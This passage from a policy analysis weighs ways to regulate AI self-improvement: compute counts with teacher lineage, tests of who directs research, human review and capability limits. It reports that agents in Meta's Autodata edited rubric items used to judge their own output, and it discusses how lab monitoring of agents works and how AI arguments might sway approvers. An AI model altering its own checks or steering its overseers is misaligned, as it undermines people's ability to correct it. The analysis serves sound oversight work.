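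Reinforcement learning is less clear. The model makes attempts and learns from them in one continuous process, so the compute for the attempts probably counts. In rejection sampling, a developer can generate all the attempts before fine-tuning starts, and then only the fine-tuning compute clearly counts. Two developers could therefore use the same amount of compute on similar attempts and report quite different totals.

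A common rule of thumb shows how much this omission matters. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, and generating text takes about 2. If the successor trains once on everything that another model writes, then

compute for writing / compute for training = (2 × writer's parameters) / (6 × successor's parameters)

The number of tokens cancels out, so the ratio depends only on the sizes of the two models. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the relevant size is the number of parameters used per token.

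| Example | Writer | Successor | Writing compared with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small model rephrases text for a large one | 3 billion | 300 billion | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 writes traces for a mid-sized Qwen model | 37 billion in use | 32 billion | 39% |
| A large model writes for a small one | 300 billion | 3 billion | 33 times as much |

These are minimum figures for a single training pass, because developers also use compute to generate text they discard. If they keep one attempt in four, generation takes four times as much compute. Training on the same text several times lowers the ratio of generation compute to training compute.

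Rephrasing text to train a large model would therefore add almost nothing to a compute count, even when model-written text makes up much of the corpus, but generating text to train a small model could add a great deal. A rule that counted this compute would most affect developers who use large models to train small ones, which is usually less worrying than the reverse.

In the DeepSeek example, a count that included the writing would still miss the most important input. If DeepSeek's 800,000 or so examples averaged 5,000 tokens each, one pass would take

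6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

That is about a thirteenth of the amount that triggers a report under the MIRI draft. Generating the examples would add about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, leaving the total far below the threshold. Yet the fine-tuned Qwen model did far better at competition mathematics than a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained directly with reinforcement learning. It did so because R1 had already learned to reason. Training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues.

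The definitions also leave unclear whether compute is totaled across successive runs on the same model. A developer might fine-tune a model ten times, using 9 × 10²¹ FLOP and fresh synthetic data each time. The total would be 9 × 10²² FLOP, nine times the reporting threshold, but no single run would reach the threshold. An inspector could argue that the ten runs count as one, especially if the developer planned them together. A final text ought to specify when runs are counted together.

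The draft's controls on chips narrow these gaps. Any cluster with more computing capacity than sixteen H100s would have to be in a declared facility, where inspectors could examine its use. But the draft lets people keep running existing models, and it suggests restricting the connections between chips as one verification method. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections than inference, the ordinary running of a finished model. Chips with slow connections can therefore be used to run a model for users but can't easily be used to train a large one. They could still be used to generate training data, because that is also inference.

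Scher and colleagues recognise that it is much harder to check what a model is doing than to check whether someone is training a new one. They thought this was tolerable because, as of August 2025, it wasn't obvious that inference with existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Anthropic now reports that Claude writes most of the company's merged code, which doesn't prove a large speed-up but makes that assumption much less safe. Scher and colleagues concede in the draft that governments would have to control inference as well as training once AI systems could automate much of AI development.

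### Counting the teacher's compute

From the start, Aguirre would control both the compute used to train models and the compute used to run them. He calls for developers to measure and report each total in a standard way, and he wants hard caps on each. Governments would set the caps in law, and chipmakers would build security features into AI chips to help enforce them. If a cap on running models also covered work inside a laboratory, it would limit the compute that models use to write data, grade answers and plan experiments.

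A regulator would still have to decide what belongs in a model's training total. The DeepSeek example is a good argument for including the teacher. Suppose that a developer spends 10²⁶ FLOP on a teacher and 10²⁴ on a student that learns from it. If the student inherits its teacher's compute, its total is

10²⁴ + 10²⁶ = 1.01 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Under a cap of 10²⁵, the student would pass on its own compute but exceed the limit by a factor of ten on the combined figure. Using the combined figure would stop a developer from putting most of the compute into a large model and then submitting a small one for approval. But it would overstate the student's ability, because it counts the student as slightly larger than its teacher, and a distilled model is usually weaker.

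If one teacher has many students, the regulator also has to decide whether they share its compute. With 100 students of 10²⁴ FLOP each, equal shares would give every student a total of

10²⁴ + 10²⁶/100 = 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

All 100 students would then fall under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer could lower each student's figure further by training more students, even if nobody ever used them. It makes more sense to count the teacher's full compute toward each student, since the teacher isn't used up when several students learn from it. But a calculation of the developer's total compute should then count the teacher only once. The students' totals add up to 1.01 × 10²⁸ FLOP, while the developer actually used 2 × 10²⁶.

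Long ancestries cause a similar problem. Suppose that every model in a series takes one unit of compute and learns from the two models before it. The simplest method is to add each new model's own compute to the totals of its two teachers. The first ten totals are then

1, 2, 4, 7, 12, 20, 33, 54, 88, 143

The developer has used only ten units of compute, but the tenth model's total is 143, because the method counts each earlier model's compute once for every path from that model to the tenth. Double counting could also affect current models. OpenAI names three GPT-5 models among those that generated data for GPT-6 Astra, and if one of those three also learned from another, the simple method would count some compute twice.

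An inspector with a complete provenance record could trace every ancestor and count it once, which would give the tenth model a total of ten. This would be a better use of the record than measuring the AI-written share of the data. But even the correct total grows with each generation, so any line of models that keeps learning from its predecessors will eventually pass a fixed cap, even if the models are small and hardly improve. The regulator would need to either raise the cap over time or ignore ancestors beyond a certain number of generations. With the second option, developers might insert extra generations to keep a large ancestor out of the count.

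There must also be a minimum contribution. If a student learns from a single paragraph by a 10²⁶ model, counting the whole 10²⁶ toward the student's compute would be absurd. A minimum share of tokens would be simple but would have the same weaknesses as any other token threshold.

Some exemption for unlabelled web text is unavoidable. Many recent web pages contain AI text, usually without naming the model. If every model trained on such pages had to count the compute of the largest model that might have contributed, a student's small project could be classed as a frontier model. But if all web text were exempt, a developer could publish a teacher model's output on a website and later collect it as web text. A rule could exempt only text that the developer neither produced nor paid for, but inspectors would then have to investigate where pages came from.

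The count would also have to include the compute behind AI models whose judgements were used in training, not just those that wrote the training text.

### Defining self-improvement in law

A legislature could try to define self-improvement directly instead of using compute or lists of methods. The MIRI draft defines twenty terms, but self-improvement is not one of them.

The related term "loss of control" suggests how much wording could affect what a definition covers. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, compared existing definitions from AI research and from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Some describe a loss of reliable direction or oversight, while others require that people have no clear path to regaining control. Some implicitly include failures of current systems, and others cover only highly advanced or superintelligent AI.

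"Self-improvement" varies just as widely in meaning. The commenter in the Red Lines discussion thought that training itself could sort of count, while Anthropic's definition of recursive self-improvement requires a system that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously. A statute that banned self-improvement without defining it could cover case B under the first meaning and leave out case C under the second, because a person approves the final run in case C.

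Apollo Research responded to the variety by dividing loss of control into three categories: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. Legislators could grade self-improvement in the same way. They might require developers to report the use of their own models' outputs and judgements, require approval when agents plan experiments, and prohibit only development that agents run from start to finish. The law would then cover routine training without banning it. The grades would still need definitions, and the hardest part would be distinguishing a person who directs the agents from one who merely approves what they do.

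### The four cases under each proposal

The differences between the approaches are easiest to see when the successor is the same size in every case. In the table below, the successor's own training takes 5 × 10²² FLOP, which is enough to require approval under the MIRI draft but not enough to be banned. The last column assumes a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP that also counts the compute of every teacher and judge.

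| Case | A Narrow Path, strict reading | MIRI draft | Compute count with ancestors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: people distil a smaller model | Forbidden | Possible if distillation is on the list | Forbidden if the teacher was above the cap |
| B: people train on checked attempts, partly with an AI judge | Forbidden | Possible if the methods are on the list | Depends on the earlier version and the judge |
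| C: agents choose the recipe, a person approves the run | Forbidden | Possible if the recipe uses listed methods | Depends on the models that wrote the data |
| D: agents design a new method and use human text | Forbidden | Refused until the method is on the list | Allowed, unless the agents' own compute counts |

*A Narrow Path* is the only one of the three that always stops cases C and D, but on the strict reading it also stops ordinary development. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would refuse the run in case D because of its architecture and training method, whether agents or people had invented them. The compute count handles case D worst, because the agents contribute no text or grades to the training data and so aren't counted as ancestors.

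The proposals also differ in what an inspector must be able to see. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors need access to chips, code and data, and Scher and colleagues add interviews with researchers and auditors inside high-risk organisations. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. A compute count requires reliable meters and a record of each model's lineage. It intrudes less on daily research but depends on developers to declare their teacher models. *A Narrow Path* requires the most detailed knowledge of the research, since an inspector has to know what each AI system contributed to a project and how much it mattered.

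The proposals also restrict different people. The MIRI draft would end frontier training almost everywhere but leave small projects alone. PleIAs, for example, trained a 600-million-parameter model entirely on synthetic text. By the same rule of thumb, one pass through its 80 billion tokens takes about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so under the draft the company could have made more than thirty passes without needing permission. *A Narrow Path*, read strictly, would forbid the same project, even though the model was tiny and people had chosen every article it learned from.

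ControlAI could allow such projects by treating an AI's role as major only when the AI decides what to try next. The PleIAs model and cases A and B would then be legal, but cases C and D would not. Inspectors would have to find out whether a person or the AI made those decisions, which they couldn't learn from a meter on the chips or a list of approved techniques.

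## Tests based on who directs the research

An inspector can determine who directed a training run by asking who chose the goal, designed the experiments, judged the results and approved the next run. The answers don't depend on who wrote the training data, so the PleIAs model, trained entirely on synthetic text, can pass this test, and a model trained only on human text can fail it.

### Evidence for each question

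Suppose a laboratory's new model is much better at geometry than its last one, and an inspector wants to know whose work produced the improvement.

| Question | Useful evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the goal? | Planning documents, messages, interviews | Someone always gave some instruction, however vague |
| Who designed the experiments? | Experiment logs that name the author of each setup | A researcher may put her name to a file that an agent wrote |
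| Who judged the results? | Records of which runs the laboratory kept or dropped, and why | An agent's summary may settle the matter before a person reads it |
| Who approved the next run? | Approval records with times, and lists of who can start a run | A signature doesn't show what the signer read |

Logs of agent activity help answer all four questions because they record what a person asked for, when she stepped in and what the agents did in between.

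The question about goals is the hardest because people give instructions at very different levels of detail. Someone who tells agents to "add 2,000 problems on circle theorems" and someone who tells them to "make the model better" have both chosen the goal, but the first leaves the agents little to decide and the second leaves them nearly everything.

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes using an ordinary user's account to ask an AI system to train the largest language model it could in its environment, without telling it how. The system trained a small model from scratch. When he asked for a better one, it tried and evaluated a range of changes, apparently with some success. The resulting model was poor, and no regulator would worry about it. But a test based only on who directs the research would put this exercise close to case D, in which agents design and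 launch the whole run. Such a test therefore needs a minimum size or capability below which it doesn't apply.

### When making the data becomes research

In most of the synthetic data projects described earlier, researchers designed the recipe and a model carried it out. In several systems from 2026, agents develop the recipe by trying a version, measuring the results and revising it.

*Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse et al., 2026) describes a Meta system that does the job of a data scientist. In the first experiment, the main agent took a computer science paper and had another model, the challenger, write a question about it with a reference answer and a grading rubric. A weak solver with 4 billion parameters and a strong one with 397 billion each answered the question three times, and a judge scored their answers. The agent accepted the question only if the strong solver averaged at least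 65%, the weak one scored below 50%, and the gap was at least 20 points. Otherwise it gave the challenger feedback on what had gone wrong and had it write a question from a different angle. An accepted question took 6.6 rounds on average. In 80% of the failed rounds, the question was too easy.

The extra rounds produced questions that separated the two solvers more clearly. The solvers scored 67.7% and 69.6% on questions from ordinary prompting, and 45.8% and 77.2% on the accepted questions. Kulikov and colleagues then trained the weak solver with reinforcement learning on 1,300 questions of each kind. On a test of the harder questions, its score rose from 36.6% to 63.2% with Autodata's questions and to 50.0% with the ordinary ones. The same model, Kimi K2.6, wrote the questions and graded the answers, so some of that gain may come from answers that better fit how Kimi grades.

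An experiment in law gives stronger evidence, because it used an existing benchmark, PRBench-Legal, and GPT-5 as a second grader. By GPT-5's grading, the small model's score rose from 0.280 to 0.441, compared with 0.377 after training on ordinary synthetic questions. The strong solver, which is about a hundred times larger and had no such training, scored 0.404. The ordinary legal questions had been too hard for GRPO to learn much from, because many attempts scored zero, and the agents made the questions easier. The benefit was small in scientific reasoning, where accuracy on an outside benchmark rose by 1.0 point, compared with 0.7 for ordinary synthetic data.

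Kulikov and colleagues also had agents improve the data scientist. One agent read records of failed attempts and diagnosed the causes, and another edited the system's prompts. A new version was kept only if it beat the version it came from on papers held back for testing. Over 233 attempts, the share of generated questions that met the criteria rose from 62.1% to 79.6%. This share measures how often the system produces acceptable questions, not how much a model learns from them.

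One of the edits removed rubric items that subtract points, because they had lowered the strong solver's scores. Rubric scores also determine whether a question meets the criteria, so the agents were changing part of the test used to judge their own work, although people had fixed the required scores and gap. In Chen and colleagues' terms, this is a small step from bounded self-refinement towards open-ended self-improvement.

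In *DATAFOUNDRY*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) put a coding agent in charge of the whole pipeline that turns documents into training examples. The agent, which runs on GPT-5.6 Sol, writes the pipeline's code, produces a small pilot set, assesses it and traces any faults to the component that caused them. It then revises that component and tries again before full production. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the resulting data averaged 28.8 in mathematics, 66.1 in finance, 78.6 in law and 46.0 in medicine. These scores were 1.3 to 3.3 points higher than those from the best rival data source in each field.

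Without this framework, an agent running on the same GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse. Its data gave average scores of 25.4, 51.7, 73.8 and 34.9, which in every field except mathematics were lower than the model's score with no specialised training data. The procedure people had built around the agent seems to have mattered a great deal. Even with it, pilot results typically began to worsen after two rounds, so Yang and colleagues stopped there.

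In *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement for Frontier Reasoning Data Synthesis*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) ran their loop for longer. The harness is the set of skills, prompts and steps a model uses to write problems. Each verified problem becomes the seed for a harder one, and after each batch an agent proposes changes to the harness. The new version replaces the old one only if at least as many of its problems are valid, a fixed solver is less accurate on them, and the percentage increase in cost is at most 1.5 times the percentage gain in difficulty, up to a maximum of 50%. For example, if the solver's accuracy is 60% on problems from the old harness and 50% on those from the new one, difficulty has risen by 20% (60/50 = 1.2), so the new harness may cost up to 30% more.

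The accuracy of the solver, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, fell from 100% to 54.8% over fourteen rounds. In a separate comparison, its accuracy fell to 59.0% when agents revised the harness after each batch, but only to 73.5% when the harness never changed. Training on the new problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on four benchmarks from 58.4% to 62.7%, while training on the best competing data raised it to 59.5%.

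| System | What agents decided | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Autodata | Each question and rubric, when to try again, edits to the prompts; in law, also which questions were good enough | The source documents, the models, the numerical criteria, the final training and tests |
| DataFoundry | The pipeline's code, which quality criteria to apply, what to revise | The documents, the list of possible criteria, the fixed interfaces, the limit of two rounds |
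| Self-improving harness | New skills, prompts and order of steps | The goal, the permitted edits, the acceptance formula, the verifier, the choice of models |

A provenance record would list the output of all three systems as synthetic data, much like NVIDIA's rewritten web pages. The four questions distinguish these systems from NVIDIA's work because agents designed most of the experiments on the data and judged many of the results, although people chose the goals and approved the training runs. These projects resemble case C on a smaller scale, in which agents choose the data recipe and a person approves the final run.

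### How laboratories measure AI-led research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes an R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of the company's own research is automated and which the company calls a prototype. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement.

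- At AL3, AI collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close human direction.
- At AL4, AI leads. It completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- At AL5, AI finds a problem, works out what to do, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it.

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the work Anthropic measured was at AL5.

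The index mainly measures who designs and carries out the work. Its AL4 level is defined as having a person supervise, but the index doesn't measure how well they do it. The 26% is also a share of work rather than of decisions. It could be mostly routine debugging, or it could include the experiments that determined the next model's training recipe, which would matter far more to a regulator.

Anthropic's own models produced the ratings from Slack messages and other internal documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. Anthropic published the figure without an outside check on the ratings. It plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams so they can monitor such measures.

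In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction, while people still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Because OpenAI's definition combines ability with supervision, it doesn't give the share of research that agents lead and can't be compared with Anthropic's 26%.

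The closest thing to an outside check came in November, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, people remained in control and used AI largely as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. These findings are compatible with the 26% figure, since AL4 work still has a human supervisor, but they don't confirm it.

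The investigation also shows why an inspector shouldn't rely on asking the staff. In informal Slack polls, employees with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into them and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company equally. In May, METR (2026) had criticised a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Interviews are better for finding out who made a particular decision than for estimating a percentage.

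### Approval without understanding

Answering the four questions perfectly still wouldn't solve the problem of a person who approves what she doesn't understand. Conitzer encountered this problem at an event in October 2026, in a working group trying to list the conditions for going ahead with recursive self-improvement. The group soon had to ask what the term covered. If it includes cases where people are still needed for some steps but AI greatly speeds up the whole process, Conitzer thinks that "already seems true today". A harder case is a system that does all the work while people only approve its proposals. They may lose track of what is going on and let the process continue because the AI argues that it is safe.

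He compares this to a judge deciding on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program in a familiar setting, researchers will find it much harder to resist a superhuman system's arguments about its even more capable successor.

Agents can also shape a decision before it reaches a person. Suppose they test 200 data recipes and present the best three to a researcher, who picks one. Picking one recipe out of 200 takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6, bits of information. The agents supply about 6.1 bits by narrowing the list to three, and the researcher supplies log₂ 3, or about 1.6, by choosing among them. This count understates her influence if she can reject all three and ask about the other 197. If she can't, or never does, the agents make most of the choice.

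The scale of the work makes close attention even harder. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Mint reports that an automated monitor checked every action before it took effect. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reached a person. Business Today puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts in a thousand. If both figures describe the same transcripts, people looked at roughly one in every one to two million this way. Such review can't give people a working knowledge of the research, though it may be a sensible way to look for misbehaviour.

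Anthropic expects such ratios to grow. The Decoder describes a scenario from the company in which people still set the direction while 100 employees do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. A rule based only on whether people set the direction would permit this.

### Minimum review and the authority to refuse

One reply is that the rule can require a minimum amount of review. For example, someone who didn't set up the agents might have to read a random sample of their experiments, rerun a few, and write down why the chosen recipe is better than the alternatives.

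Meeting such a requirement would take a larger share of development time as agents become faster. Suppose a development cycle takes 100 days, including ten for human review. If agents do everything else ten times as fast, the cycle takes 9 + 10 = 19 days, and review accounts for more than half of it. If they did everything else instantly, the cycle would still take ten days. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the principle that the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole can become. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become the constraint at Anthropic.

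Minimum review would therefore limit the speed of research as well as check its quality. Supporters of loop-closure rules would welcome that limit, but it would also give companies a strong reason to shorten the reviews, or to have AI summarise so much of the material that reviewers read a page written by an agent instead of the experiments themselves.

An inspector could test whether a researcher understands the proposals she approves by planting faulty ones among them, much as airport security services insert images of weapons into the X-ray queue. Counting her hours wouldn't show this, since she could spend an afternoon on material she doesn't follow. Suppose that she receives 400 proposals and that 20 of them contain a planted flaw, such as test questions copied into the training data. Rejecting 15 of the 20 would be evidence that she understands what she approves. A colleague who approves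 the whole list would catch none, and one who rejects a tenth at random to look careful would catch about two while also turning down about 38 sound proposals. The method works only for flaws that the inspector can invent, and the worst flaws in a very advanced system may be too hard for the inspector to recognize as well.

A reviewer who spots a flaw must also be able to act on it. If only her manager can stop a run, or if refusing delays a launch on which her bonus depends, her approval is weak evidence of her opinion. An inspector can ask how often reviewers refused in the past year, what happened to those runs, and whether anyone overruled the refusals. If there were no refusals, the inspector has reason to submit a few deliberately flawed proposals to check whether the reviewers approve everything or the earlier proposals were simply good.

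### Independent audit

Someone outside the company has to carry out these checks. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argues in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* that private organisations should do it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to document catastrophic risks, including those from internal use of their models. Neither law provides a way to verify that developers follow their own plans. Ball compares this to a stock market where companies must publish accounts that nobody audits.

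His verification bodies, overseen by federal agencies, would check whether laboratories live up to their own safety and security claims, and would report both publicly and privately. Ball doubts that officials could currently write good technical standards, and he thinks private bodies would be better at hiring experts and adopting new technology. These bodies could also start work without waiting for a law, since an insurer could agree to cover some of a laboratory's legal liability only if the laboratory passed verification. As a guide to cost, Ball estimates that audit fees average under 0.1% of a listed company's revenue.

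Ball acknowledges that new companies might not be able to afford the process, that auditors might be too lenient with the industry or join it in lobbying against newcomers, and that the process might become a formality. He also discloses that he advises organisations in this field and holds a small stake in an AI insurance start-up.

Box-ticking would be especially harmful here, because an auditor who only checks that every run has a signature makes the same mistake as the researcher who signed without reading. Ball's plan also starts from what laboratories claim, so an auditor would need a definite claim to verify in order to enforce a loop-closure rule, such as "a named researcher chose the design of every run above this size".

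METR's work at Anthropic shows both the value and the limits of private review. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models. METR was independent enough to disagree with Anthropic. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

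However, Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, conceded that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that disclosing the causes of the speed-up would show others how to go faster. A detailed public account of how AI speeds up research could indeed spread the feedback that a loop-closure rule is meant to stop. The obvious compromise is for a regulator to read the full version in confidence, but METR did its assessment by invitation, with no such arrangement in place.

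### Limits on capability instead of method

The commenter in the Red Lines discussion suggested another option, which is to limit what a model can do regardless of how it was made. The limit would apply whether people or agents designed the model, so a company would gain nothing by having a person sign off on the design. A capability limit also addresses the underlying worry more directly, since a weak model is rarely dangerous however it was made.

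The main drawback is that a developer may discover a model is over the limit only after training it, since capabilities are hard to predict beforehand. Testing at release would reveal this even later. The Indian Express reports that the models behind the acceleration at Anthropic were unreleased and used internally. An effective limit would have to cover internal models as soon as they can do useful research.

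Measurement is also difficult here. Infobae reports that METR cautioned that Anthropic's capability index consists of tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement. A model might also score below its ability because the testers used it badly or the developer had a reason to keep the score down.

Even when a threshold is written down, people can disagree about whether it has been crossed. Anthropic's safety policy contains one for "dramatic acceleration", which concerns the speed of progress rather than capability. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks the company appears to have crossed it. When METR's findings came out, McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood in relation to the policy.

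A drafter can combine the two approaches by applying the questions about direction only above a certain level of capability. IFP, a think tank, proposes something similar. It would specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. Policy would encourage a company that exceeded a threshold to move computing power and staff into new applications of AI or into making further automation safer. Conitzer's small language model would never reach such a threshold, and neither would most of the small research projects that a strict reading of *A Narrow Path* would forbid.

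### The verdicts on cases A to D

The table shows how three tests apply to the four cases. The first requires only that a person approve the run. The second requires people to design the main experiments and judge their results. The third limits capability.

| Case | Human approval | Human design and judgement | Capability limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: people distil a smaller model | Allowed | Allowed | Depends on the student |
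| B: people train on checked attempts, partly with an AI judge | Allowed | Allowed | Depends on the successor |
| C: agents choose the recipe and run the experiments, a person approves the final run | Allowed | Forbidden | Depends on the successor |
| D: agents design and launch everything, using human text | Forbidden | Forbidden | Depends on the successor |

Both tests of direction permit cases A and B and forbid case D. A simple provenance flag wrongly catches A and B and misses D. In case B, the AI judge grades individual attempts, but people decide whether the training worked. If the team also let the judge pick the checkpoints and change the reward, people would no longer be judging the results, and B would start to resemble C.

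A capability limit can reverse these verdicts. If case B produces the most capable model in the world, the limit may forbid it, even though people made every important decision. If case D produces a model as weak as Conitzer's, the limit allows it. Both results will satisfy someone who mainly fears what a model can do, but not someone who objects to AI systems running their own development.

Case C remains in dispute because the researcher approves a recipe that the agents designed. Those who think the researcher still directs the work can argue that delegation is normal. The head of an engineering firm approves bridges she couldn't have designed, and people don't conclude that she has lost control of the firm. But she can hire a second team of engineers to check the first, and both teams are legally accountable. The researcher in case C may have no independent expert who understands the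 agents' recipe, and a second AI system, particularly one from the same developer, may miss the same errors as the first.

A minimum review requirement splits case C in two. If the researcher reads samples, reruns experiments, catches most of the planted flaws and has sometimes refused a run, people still have a real say in what the successor becomes. If she only signs a summary, her signature is almost the only difference between case C and case D.

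Whether case C should be legal when the researcher reviews proposals carefully depends on the rule's purpose. If the rule is meant to keep people able to notice and correct a bad successor, careful review serves that purpose well, and a drafter could allow case C on that condition. The quality of the review matters much less for a rule meant to prevent a runaway increase in speed, because careful review leaves the feedback intact unless the researcher rejects proposals.
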